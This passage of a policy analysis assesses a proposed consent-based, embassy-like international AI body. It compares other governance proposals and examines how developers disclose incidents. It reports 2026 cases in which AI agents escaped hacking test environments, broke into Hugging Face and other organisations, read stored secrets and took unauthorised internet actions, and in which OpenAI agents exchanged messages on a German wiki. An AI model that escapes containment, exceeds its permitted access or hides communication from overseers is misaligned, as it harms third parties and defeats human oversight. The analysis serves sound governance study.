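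The two positions overlap. Chayes and Chayes accept sanctions in "egregious cases". Downs and colleagues concede that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, though they doubt that anyone knows how to bring about such changes deliberately. An AI body would be trying to bring about such a change if it set out to convince governments that they had underrated a danger.

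Later evidence tends to support Downs and colleagues. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe had clear wording and gave its members enough time to comply, but the more capable governments did not comply better than the others. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise a review which found that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended results, except in trade and finance. They recommend enforcement mechanisms for other fields. The same review found that successful treaties worked through socialisation and norms more than through long legal processes, which partly supports Chayes and Chayes. There is also a selection problem, since states may attach penalties mainly to agreements they already want to succeed.

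### When information is enough

An example shows when each side's advice would work. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop their developers from training models above a certain size. Each government can then restrain its developers or let them race. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to the two governments on an arbitrary scale, with the American value first.

| | China restrains | China races |
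|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best, but a government that restrains alone gets nothing. If Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China will restrain, its average payoff is 2.5 from racing and 2 from restraint. So it races, and if Beijing reasons the same way, both end up with 2. Restraint becomes the better choice for either government once it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to restrain.

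An embassy-like body could help here without punishing anyone. If its staff in both countries saw enough to raise each government's estimate to 90 per cent, restraint would be worth 3.6 and racing 2.9. Each government would also need to know that the other had received the same reassurance, which a shared body can arrange more easily than two rival intelligence services. Honest staff would sometimes report bad news, and both countries would then race. The staff could not raise either estimate much if developers controlled what they saw.

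If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a lead in AI would bring a military advantage, each government would do better by racing whatever the other did. Even if the staff could prove that China was holding back, Washington would get 5 by racing and 4 by keeping its promise. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Downs and colleagues believe is common in serious agreements. A penalty of 2 for breaking a bargain that the other side keeps would restore the numbers in the table. The governments would still need information to trust each other, so a penalty would not make the body redundant.

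If the governments face the same choice repeatedly, they can impose the penalty themselves, since each can threaten to race once it catches the other cheating. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that scholars have long seen international institutions as suppliers of the information that makes such reciprocity possible. Suppose that discovery leads both countries to race from then on, and that each values the next round at 90 per cent of the present one. Cheating then benefits a country only if it stays hidden for at least eleven rounds. If each values the next round at half the present one, two rounds are enough.

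This kind of reciprocity could work poorly for AI. A government that expects the next two years to decide who leads will care little about retaliation in year five. If winning one race gave a country a permanent lead, its rival might have no effective way to retaliate, and the staff's report would come too late to matter.

### What consent can and cannot achieve

Some of the body's tasks need no compulsion because the people involved already want roughly the same thing. Governments that have agreed to report incidents need a common definition of an incident, and many will need help filling in the forms. Negotiators need someone to tell them what is technically possible. Most governments would also want to pass on a warning about a model spreading through hospital networks, though a developer might hesitate. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel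 and Kaspersen, takes a similar view of AI governance more broadly. Of the five components it proposes, only the one with limited enforcement powers would require a treaty.

A body that can inspect only with consent is unlikely to find what someone has decided to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme that defectors eventually revealed. Inspection rights don't guarantee discovery either, since an opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme. But once the IAEA had a lead, it could demand access and report a refusal. If an engineer told the embassy-like body about a hidden training run, its staff could only ask the developer for access.

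The body also could not make a government keep an agreement that had come to work against its interests. Members would probably have to enforce a demanding agreement, such as a halt to training the largest models, with their own penalties, for example a ban on selling advanced chips to a country that broke it. The staff could tell members whether a breach had occurred, but they would then be doing much the same job as IAEA inspectors, and developers would be about as candid with them as governments are with the IAEA.

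## Proposed AI institutions and the powers each would hold

People have proposed international AI bodies with powers ranging from none to banning the training of large models. An embassy-like body would be one of the weaker ones. A more powerful body would not necessarily know more about AI developers, because some of the stronger proposals leave nearly all contact with companies to national governments.

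### Bodies that would only find facts

The Global AI Observatory would collect facts about AI for the whole world, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does about the climate, but much faster. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) proposed six tasks for it in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. It would keep a database of AI incidents, maintain a registry of the systems that affect the most people, gather data on topics such as AI spending, study AI's effects on jobs, schools and health, draft model laws, and publish an annual report.

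The proposed body would primarily serve governments and would have no power to compel anyone. Most of its information about developers would come from incident reports and the registry. Mulgan and colleagues hoped it would also set rules for access to models and reward whistleblowers, but they did not explain why a developer would follow the rules. They acknowledged that the UN had already created many digital committees with little effect, and that the United States, China, Britain, the EU and India would all need convincing. They also acknowledged that few politicians felt able to challenge companies that might cut their citizens off from popular products.

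Almost three months after publishing the proposal, the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, sent the UN a broader plan, *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). The observatory is one of the plan's five parts and has four registries, including one that tracks how each AI system has performed in tests and in the countries using it. Another part would have limited enforcement powers, perhaps through a "technology passport" that would make it easier to assess a system across borders. Companies would give technical advice but have no final say over the rules. The plan's organisers admitted that they had not worked out how to keep such bodies neutral or settle disputes within them.

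The proposed International Panel on AI Safety more closely resembles the embassy-like body. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wanted experts from around the world to assess what AI can do, where it is heading and how dangerous it is, and to report to policymakers and the public. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information, and it would avoid acquiring any power to regulate or make policy.

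An embassy-like body would offer developers much the same bargain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was one of the panel's seven proposers, so at least one developer's chief found the bargain acceptable in principle. His support is weak evidence of what a company would do in practice, since endorsing a panel that doesn't exist requires nothing of the company. When the EU sought access to Mythos in 2026, Anthropic said it first needed clearance from Washington. The proposers also left several problems unsolved, including how to find stable funding, attract enough countries and keep politics out.

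The panel's scientists would write assessments from time to time, as the UN's current scientific panel does. The embassy-like body's staff would instead stay near the developers and be on call in a crisis.

People have also suggested a private non-profit that would monitor frontier AI projects with the developers' permission and recommend what governments should do about them. If it hired the best people, governments might come to follow its advice by default. Congress could even authorise the president in advance to act on that advice, which would give the non-profit some indirect coercive power, much as the IAEA's board has when it reports a country to the Security Council. The organisation could instead start as a treaty agency with the power to shut down dangerous projects.

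A looser version is a forum where developers, governments and campaigners agree on voluntary rules for disclosing safety information. It could start once two or three influential developers joined, but it would struggle to track large training runs because companies and governments publish little about them.

A private organisation could open within months and would not need a treaty. But it would have no functional immunity, so after a fatal accident the victims' lawyers could get its notes with an ordinary court order. Governments would also be warier of sharing secrets with it.

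### Bodies that would link governments and regulators

In 2024, leading AI scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The body would ensure that states adopt a few minimum measures: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response).

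Under the scientists' plan, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without human control or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Outside auditors would have access to the developers' staff, systems and records. Because developers would report to their own governments, the international body would learn about them mainly through national authorities. Secretive governments might accept this more easily than foreign staff near their laboratories, but each member would have to rely on the others' honesty. For example, American officials would know only what Beijing chose to tell them about Alibaba's safeguards.

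At first, the Venice body would be unable to force states to adopt the measures. Later, its members might make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. The scientists said that states would eventually have to go further than this body, and that nobody yet had the science needed to control very advanced AI.

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO). Its purpose would be to prevent an AI catastrophe, the one aim Bayer thinks every state could share. The founding agreement would leave out human rights and other divisive values. GAITO would include companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments, and governments could veto its basic ethical standards. It would monitor progress towards artificial general intelligence, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises.

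GAITO's power would come from keeping a central register of the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which other software uses advanced AI models. A company that wanted to offer such an API would have to sign a contract accepting GAITO's standards, and a company or user that broke them could lose access. National authorities would handle enforcement. Bayer's main precedent is ICANN, which manages internet domain names through private contracts and can make a website's address stop working.

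Bayer concedes that companies could physically create as many APIs as they like, so the bottleneck would exist only in law. A group of connected, narrower AI systems could also be as dangerous as a general one, and a superintelligent system without an API could still act through people. The bottleneck would also miss models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, and models that escape from internal tests, as the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems did.

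Her broader claim, that only international bodies that control a bottleneck can carry out their missions effectively, directly challenges the embassy-like body. Her example is the International Monetary Fund, which controls its loans. But whether a body needs such control depends on its mission. The fund could not rescue a country's finances without money to lend, whereas the IPCC can assess climate science without controlling anything. If an embassy-like body got a genuine warning to the right official in Brazil within an hour, it would have done that part of its job without compelling anyone.

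OpenAI proposed several versions of an international AI body in 2026, with different amounts of power. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global body that included China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is mostly about American law. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation ran past its deadline. Internationally, the blueprint calls on democracies to set up trusted channels for sharing information and to coordinate responses to serious incidents, which is close to what an embassy-like body would provide. This focus on democracies, along with the tighter export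 controls it proposes to preserve America's lead in chips, would make it harder to bring in China, which is promoting an international AI organisation of its own. In its policy agenda, published the day after the blueprint, OpenAI (2026) added that policymakers should begin to consider international bodies for coordinating on AI risks and incidents.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in the Financial Times on 1 July. He proposed a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Losing access would be a real penalty for a country that had come to depend on the technology. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question because outsiders can barely see into the data centres where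 developers train their models.

By September the company was asking for less. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that CAISI and national industry bodies would run the new standard-setting effort, building on AI security institutes in ten countries, from Kenya to Japan. China was not one of the ten. The standards would not be licences or require a review before release, and each government would decide whether to put them into law. They would cover three subjects:

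- how far a company's AI has taken over the work of building its own successors, which OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement
- when automated research should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity

A shared severity scale would be useful to an embassy-like body, whose staff would otherwise have to explain to every member how serious an incident is. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that, the weekend before OpenAI published its proposal, American and Chinese officials had discussed notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. They would also have to decide which incidents were serious enough to report.

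OpenAI raised few objections to its own international proposals, but it warned in its June blueprint that new institutions should take on duties gradually and only as they get the staff and money. It also based its case to Washington partly on American influence, writing that failing to lead might weaken the networks that the United States and its allies already have, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). This argument may persuade American officials, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason not to take part.

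### Bodies that could impose costs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, based on whether their regulators enforced common safety standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

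Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. Governments commonly prefer to leave the enforcement of sanctions to others, and this requirement is a clever answer to that problem. A government that quietly stopped enforcing the bans would risk losing its own access to markets. States could escape the duty only by agreeing to drop it.

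The organisation would know little about AI developers because national regulators would deal with the companies, partly to keep industrial secrets from spreading. It would monitor companies directly only in countries that asked for help. Trager and colleagues warn that states might still try to use its monitoring to gain access to frontier technology. They also say the scheme needs international agreement on minimum standards, may have to start with a few countries, and would not cover military AI.

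The threat of a ban would be strongest against countries that depend on foreign markets. It is hard to imagine Kenya, or even Japan, banning everything American companies made with American AI because the United States had failed an inspection.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, share AI's benefits, monitor whether countries kept to its safeguards, and eventually audit data centres. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system of AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in the chip supply chain, while each of the goods under nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

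The scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Belfield says it would be much less attractive if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers found better algorithms or could spread training across many sites. A country that learned to make its own advanced chips would also have less to lose. He thinks building the institutions could take years or decades.

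The most restrictive proposal would stop frontier AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would give control to a council of the United States and China, which could later admit other countries. A technical body under the council would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

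The treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the usual threshold for a frontier model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that limit. Developers would need approval for runs above 10²² operations. Governments would find the world's AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and check how they were used. They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers to expose breaches. States outside the treaty could face sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

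Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their proposed treaty. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and investors would lose money. The treaty would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. Better algorithms might make the limits obsolete, and the political will does not exist yet. They still prefer the treaty to lighter regulation because, in their view, no regulator or international standards body knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

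The table compares the embassy-like body with these proposals. Only the draft treaty on superintelligence would clearly give an institution more knowledge of developers, and the institution would get that knowledge by compulsion.

| Body | What it would learn about developers | Whom it would mainly serve | What it could force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Observatory | Incident reports, a registry of important systems, general data | Governments and the public | Nothing |
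| International Panel on AI Safety | Detailed information that companies volunteer | Governments and the public | Nothing |
| Private monitor or forum | Whatever developers permit or disclose | Governments, developers and the public | Nothing, unless a law gives effect to its advice |
| **Embassy-like body** | Close knowledge, by consent, from staff near each developer | Its member states | Nothing |
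| OpenAI's standards (September 2026) | Progress in automated AI research, incidents on a common scale | Governments that choose to use the standards | Nothing, unless national law adopts them |
| Venice body | What national authorities pass on | Its member states | Nothing at first; later, perhaps loss of market access |
| GAITO | Signs of progress towards general AI, contracts with API providers | States, companies and other members | Loss of API access, through national authorities |
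| International AI Organization | Little, since it mostly examines national regulators | Certified countries | Import bans and loss of chips, through member states |
| International AI Agency with chip agreement | Compliance with safeguards, data centre audits | Countries in the scheme | Loss of advanced chips |
| Superintelligence agreement | Where AI chips are, what they do, what researchers are working on | The United States and China first, then other members | Limits on training and research, sanctions, disruption of projects |

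### Does a weak body lead to a stronger one?

Most of the people who proposed weak bodies hoped they would lead to something stronger. Mulgan and colleagues call their observatory a "necessary condition" for serious regulation, and Suleyman and colleagues think a successful panel could lead to further cooperation. Bayer expects GAITO to add branches and optional protocols once states have agreed on the minimum. Scher and colleagues, whose proposal is among the strongest, include a staged path to their treaty.

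These are mostly hopes that one stage will lead to the next, but a step can be necessary for regulation without making regulation more likely. Belfield comes closest to explaining why one stage would produce another. He argues that once institutions exist, they create pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop free riders. For example, a government whose companies submit to testing has a reason to want its rivals' companies tested too. His agency would grow out of testing by national AI security institutes and cooperation between them. Governments had begun both by 2024, but no international body yet audits data centres, which is the last of his five phases.

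The IAEA grew stronger over time. States founded it in 1957 with limited inspection rights, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly extended them. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, governments agreed on a protocol that helps the agency look for undeclared sites. By contrast, members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would put American secrets at risk without catching cheats.

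The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the IAEA was a convenient tool for doing so. Two cases can't settle the matter, but the difference between them suggests that an existing AI body would probably speed up the adoption of stronger rules if powerful governments already wanted them. It is less clear that the body would make those governments want stronger rules.

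An embassy-like body would be especially hard to strengthen, because developers would admit its staff on the understanding that they posed no threat to them. If the founders announced that inspections would come later, a careful company lawyer would treat each visit as gathering evidence for them. If the founders added the powers without warning, developers would feel tricked. Arguing for the body as a first step towards a stronger one can therefore undermine the candour it needs from the start.

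A separate inspectorate would avoid most of this problem. The embassy-like body could share its methods with the inspectorate, such as incident definitions and ways of testing a model without revealing its weights, while keeping its files confidential. Alternatively, under OpenAI's September proposal, governments could write international standards into their own laws. A common severity scale might then become the basis of a legal duty to report incidents, enforced by fines from a national regulator. The international body would gain no powers, but developers would know that its definitions could lead to fines.

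A gradual approach may also take too long. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer states wait, the more likely chips are to spread, supply bottlenecks to loosen and AI progress to speed up, any of which could make reliable monitoring impossible. If governments spend five years building trust, the next stage may no longer work. Work on tracking chips should therefore start before an embassy-like body has proved itself.

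### Could it take the place of a stronger one?

A weak body might also give governments an excuse to do nothing more. After a frightening AI incident, ministers could double the embassy-like body's budget, say they had acted and put off harder negotiations for another year.

AI companies might encourage this. OpenAI excluded licensing from its September standards, and in its June blueprint it asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks. According to SiliconANGLE, analysts writing for the Brookings Institution argued that the G7 should accept the industry's offer of help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

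But OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements less than two weeks before the company proposed its voluntary international standards. On 30 November, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a policy of starting with safeguards that everyone accepts and strengthening the rules as AI improves. The company may want stricter rules at home than abroad, or it may be undecided.

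A weak body can displace a strong one only if governments would otherwise have created the strong one. They seem unlikely to do so now, as Scher and colleagues admit. But a serious AI incident could change governments' minds quickly, and even a small chance of a strong treaty may be worth protecting.

Whether the weak body is worth founding depends heavily on how much good it would do, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that a strong treaty has a 10 per cent chance of being agreed within ten years, and that an embassy-like body would do a twentieth as much good as the treaty but add nothing once the treaty existed. Founding the body is then worthwhile unless it cuts the treaty's chances to about 5 per cent. If the body would do only a hundredth as much good, a drop from 10 to 9 per cent is enough to make founding it a mistake. If it makes the treaty more likely, there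 is no trade-off. Accepting a large drop in the treaty's chances therefore makes sense for someone who expects the body's incident channel to prevent real disasters, but not for someone who expects mostly meetings and reports.

Weak bodies can also hinder each other. Mulgan and colleagues thought the greatest risk was a collection of unconnected efforts, none with much influence. If an embassy-like body duplicated the UN panel or the network of AI security institutes, a ministry with only one AI expert would have less of her time for other meetings.

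To make it harder for governments to use the body as an excuse for inaction, the founders could set a date, perhaps after five years, when members must decide whether its powers are still adequate. They could also have the director report each year what the staff asked to see and could not. Publishing a single total of refusals for all developers would be less likely to create an informal blacklist than naming those who refused, although there are so few frontier developers that people in the industry could probably guess who they were.

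## Knowing AI developers closely

The staff of an embassy-like body would have to know what an AI developer's models can do, including the unreleased ones, and what it plans to train next, with how much computing power. To know the developer closely, they would also have to follow how its safeguards work, what has gone wrong, and who in the company decides whether to go ahead. Governments already learn something about all of this from voluntary reports, legal filings, tests, employees and satellite images. But they learn most of it when a model goes on sale or after it has caused trouble, and each of the fullest accounts goes to a single government.

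### Voluntary reports

In 2023 the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own reports on how they follow the code. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted 24 reports by late November 2025, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* puts the total for the first round at 25. Only organisations in countries that belonged to the OECD or a related AI group could take part, which excluded Chinese developers such as Alibaba.

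The first version had 39 questions, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable", and about a third of the reports referred back to earlier answers. Only one organisation wrote mainly about particular models, while thirteen described the company as a whole and ten mixed the two. As a result, the reports contain a fair amount about committees and procedures but very little about any one model.

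In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answered only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. When asked about testing in secure environments, it listed restricted access, audit logs and monitoring. Fifteen months later, its models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The answers may well have been accurate, but nobody could have judged from them whether the environment would contain the models.

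The OECD launched a second version of the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models and companies that only use them. More than 50 organisations promised to report, according to the OECD (2026). The launch list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, along with the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that a report takes about three or four hours to complete. That makes it easy to take part, but it is too little time to explain a frontier developer's safeguards properly.

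*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody verifies the reports either. It also examines which AI risks 200 of the world's largest listed companies acknowledge in public documents. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend). The sample excluded several leading developers because they were not listed companies.

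Outsiders struggle to fill the gaps in what AI developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) graded 13 developers on how much they disclose. Seven prepared their own reports. The index's team wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and these scored about half as much on average. Companies that decline to write a report are probably more secretive already, but some of the difference must come from facts that only the company could have supplied.

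### What the law makes developers report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. For models they use internally, they must send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The bill originally made the internal assessments public too, but amendments made them confidential, according to an analysis by the legislature.

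A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York and Illinois use the same definition, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

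The Hugging Face breach may not have met that definition. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. But nobody was hurt, and it is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI and how much the breach revealed about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that, under the law, a company has to settle such questions before it reports, even though reports are supposed to help settle them.

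The European Union asks for more. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice, gives developers a recognised way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, though the duties are not, and the chapter's drafters expected them to fall on between five and 15 companies. The deadline for a first report depends on what happened:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
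- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights

The period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

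The code also covers matters about which other governments learn almost nothing. By the time a model goes on sale, the AI Office should have a report on what the model can do, how its safeguards work and where they fall short, and how the company decided to proceed. The company must also describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and set out who is responsible for managing its risks, from the board down to operational teams. A developer acting in good faith can submit most of this up to 15 working days late.

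An embassy-like body would want this information, but it has no obvious way to get it from the European Commission. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. An international organisation is not a country, so the body's founders might need the law changed.

Even mandatory reports depend on the company's judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California and the EU, covers the models OpenAI has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally. Its staff decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then whether any law requires them to report it.

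### Testers, reviewers, employees and chips

National AI security institutes see models before the public does. OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with the American and British institutes in August 2024, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits their tests with concrete improvements to the company's safeguards. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote in July that the government was already testing models, although the federal framework for the tests was unfinished. Through these agreements, the institutes learn about a model's capabilities and safeguards, usually in the weeks before its release, but they learn much less about what the company will train next or who approved it.

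Developers sometimes give private reviewers access. In October 2026 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. OpenAI had given two researchers access for three weeks. An embassy-like body could ask for similar terms, and because its staff would live nearby, they could return later to see what had changed.

Employees know the most about a developer's work, but they also face the greatest risk if they talk about it. California's law protects some of them from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague able to deal with it. The law does not cover reports to international organisations, so an engineer who reported the same danger to the body's staff could not rely on this protection. Contractors were protected in an earlier version of the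 bill but not in the final law. The body could reasonably ask to be added to the list of protected recipients as a condition of opening an office in California.

The body would need nobody's permission to study data centres. Satellite pictures, building permits and power contracts show roughly how large a site is, often months before it opens. Suppose a site holds 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and that a training run uses 40 per cent of this capacity for 90 days:

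100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about three times California's threshold for a frontier model. The body would therefore know that the developer could train such a model there, but not whether the developer was using the chips to train one large model, run experiments or answer customers' questions.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The attack on Hugging Face became public fastest because the victim noticed it. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, summarises a Reuters timeline in which OpenAI's agent first tried to leave its test environment around 9 July and was inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's staff found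 clues in their own logs that weekend, and the company told the public on 21 July.

The details emerged a month later, in late August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's technical report. The agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. During that month, outside experts could not tell whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards before developing a model further. Fortune (2026) reported that the answer might depend on the severity of the flaws the models had exploited.

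OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching through 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing contractor, Irregular, had left them connected. When Anthropic published the cases on 30 July, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

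The search also missed a set of test runs. In August, while putting together records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The news site The Information made Meta's case public, and Meta then confirmed it to Fortune (2026). Irregular, which ran the test, had accidentally given the model access to the internet. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during another Irregular test, but Willison (2026) records that Google confirmed it only in the autumn. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that a government tester, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the institute had deliberately connected it.

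Another incident seems to have come out against the developer's wishes. A group of OpenAI's agents had used part of a German wiki to exchange messages. Four outside researchers took the story to Reuters, and two anonymous people told the news agency that OpenAI had known for weeks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* reports that OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI then promised a framework for deciding when to disclose such incidents.

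| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days for the attack, 10 for its source |
| Claude models, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Claude model, fourth case | January | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About 8 months |
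| Gemini, three companies | May | Google confirmed it | About 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | Not clear | Outside researchers and Reuters | Weeks after OpenAI knew, according to two anonymous sources |

Stricter deadlines would have shortened few of these delays. The Californian and European deadlines run from the day the developer finds out, and Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them. For most of the time between April and July, Anthropic did not know about the cases, so a body that relied on developers' candour would not have known about them either.

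Once OpenAI had described its breach, Anthropic needed two days to find the first three cases in its own records. An embassy-like body could have helped by privately asking every frontier developer to make the same search on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement. It might also have noticed that several developers used the same contractor. But Anthropic's first search missed a case, so the body's staff should be only a little reassured if a developer reports finding nothing.

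### A model nobody outside has seen

Suppose a Californian company finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March, and its engineers start using it to write code in April. On 10 May, during a test, Heron escapes the test environment and reads some files at a Portuguese logistics company. Nobody is hurt. The developer notices on 20 May. Heron goes on sale on 1 September.

| Channel | What the body could learn about Heron | When |
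|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima report | How the company manages risk in general, and probably nothing about Heron | At the company's next update, if it makes one |
| California's law | A public summary of Heron's risk assessments; the earlier summaries on internal use stay with the state | 1 September |
| EU code | At most a public summary; the AI Office would get the full report and perhaps news of the break-in by 25 May | 1 September or later |
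| National AI institute | Test results, if the company submits Heron and the institute shares them | Perhaps August |
| Outside reviewers | Whatever the company lets them examine and publish | Perhaps months after their visit |
| Data on chips and sites | That the company could train a model of Heron's size | Before 1 March |
| Press and former employees | Perhaps a garbled account of the break-in | Impossible to predict |
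| The body's own staff, by consent | That Heron exists, roughly what it can do, who is using it and who approved that; the break-in | From April; the break-in from 20 May |

Before the summer, the body's own staff would be its only substantial source of information about Heron, and everything they learned would depend on the company's consent. If the company stayed silent until September, the body would know about as much as it could learn from reading newspapers carefully and looking at some satellite pictures.

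The contract between the body and the developer could set a minimum level of disclosure. For example, the developer might agree to notify the body within a week whenever a large part of its staff began to use an unreleased model. This would take the developer little effort, and the body would know when to start asking questions. In the Heron case, the body's staff could have asked in April how the company kept its hacking tests separate from the internet.

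### Would developers tell a body that cannot compel them?

Airlines and nuclear power companies have long reported their mistakes to organisations that could not punish them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

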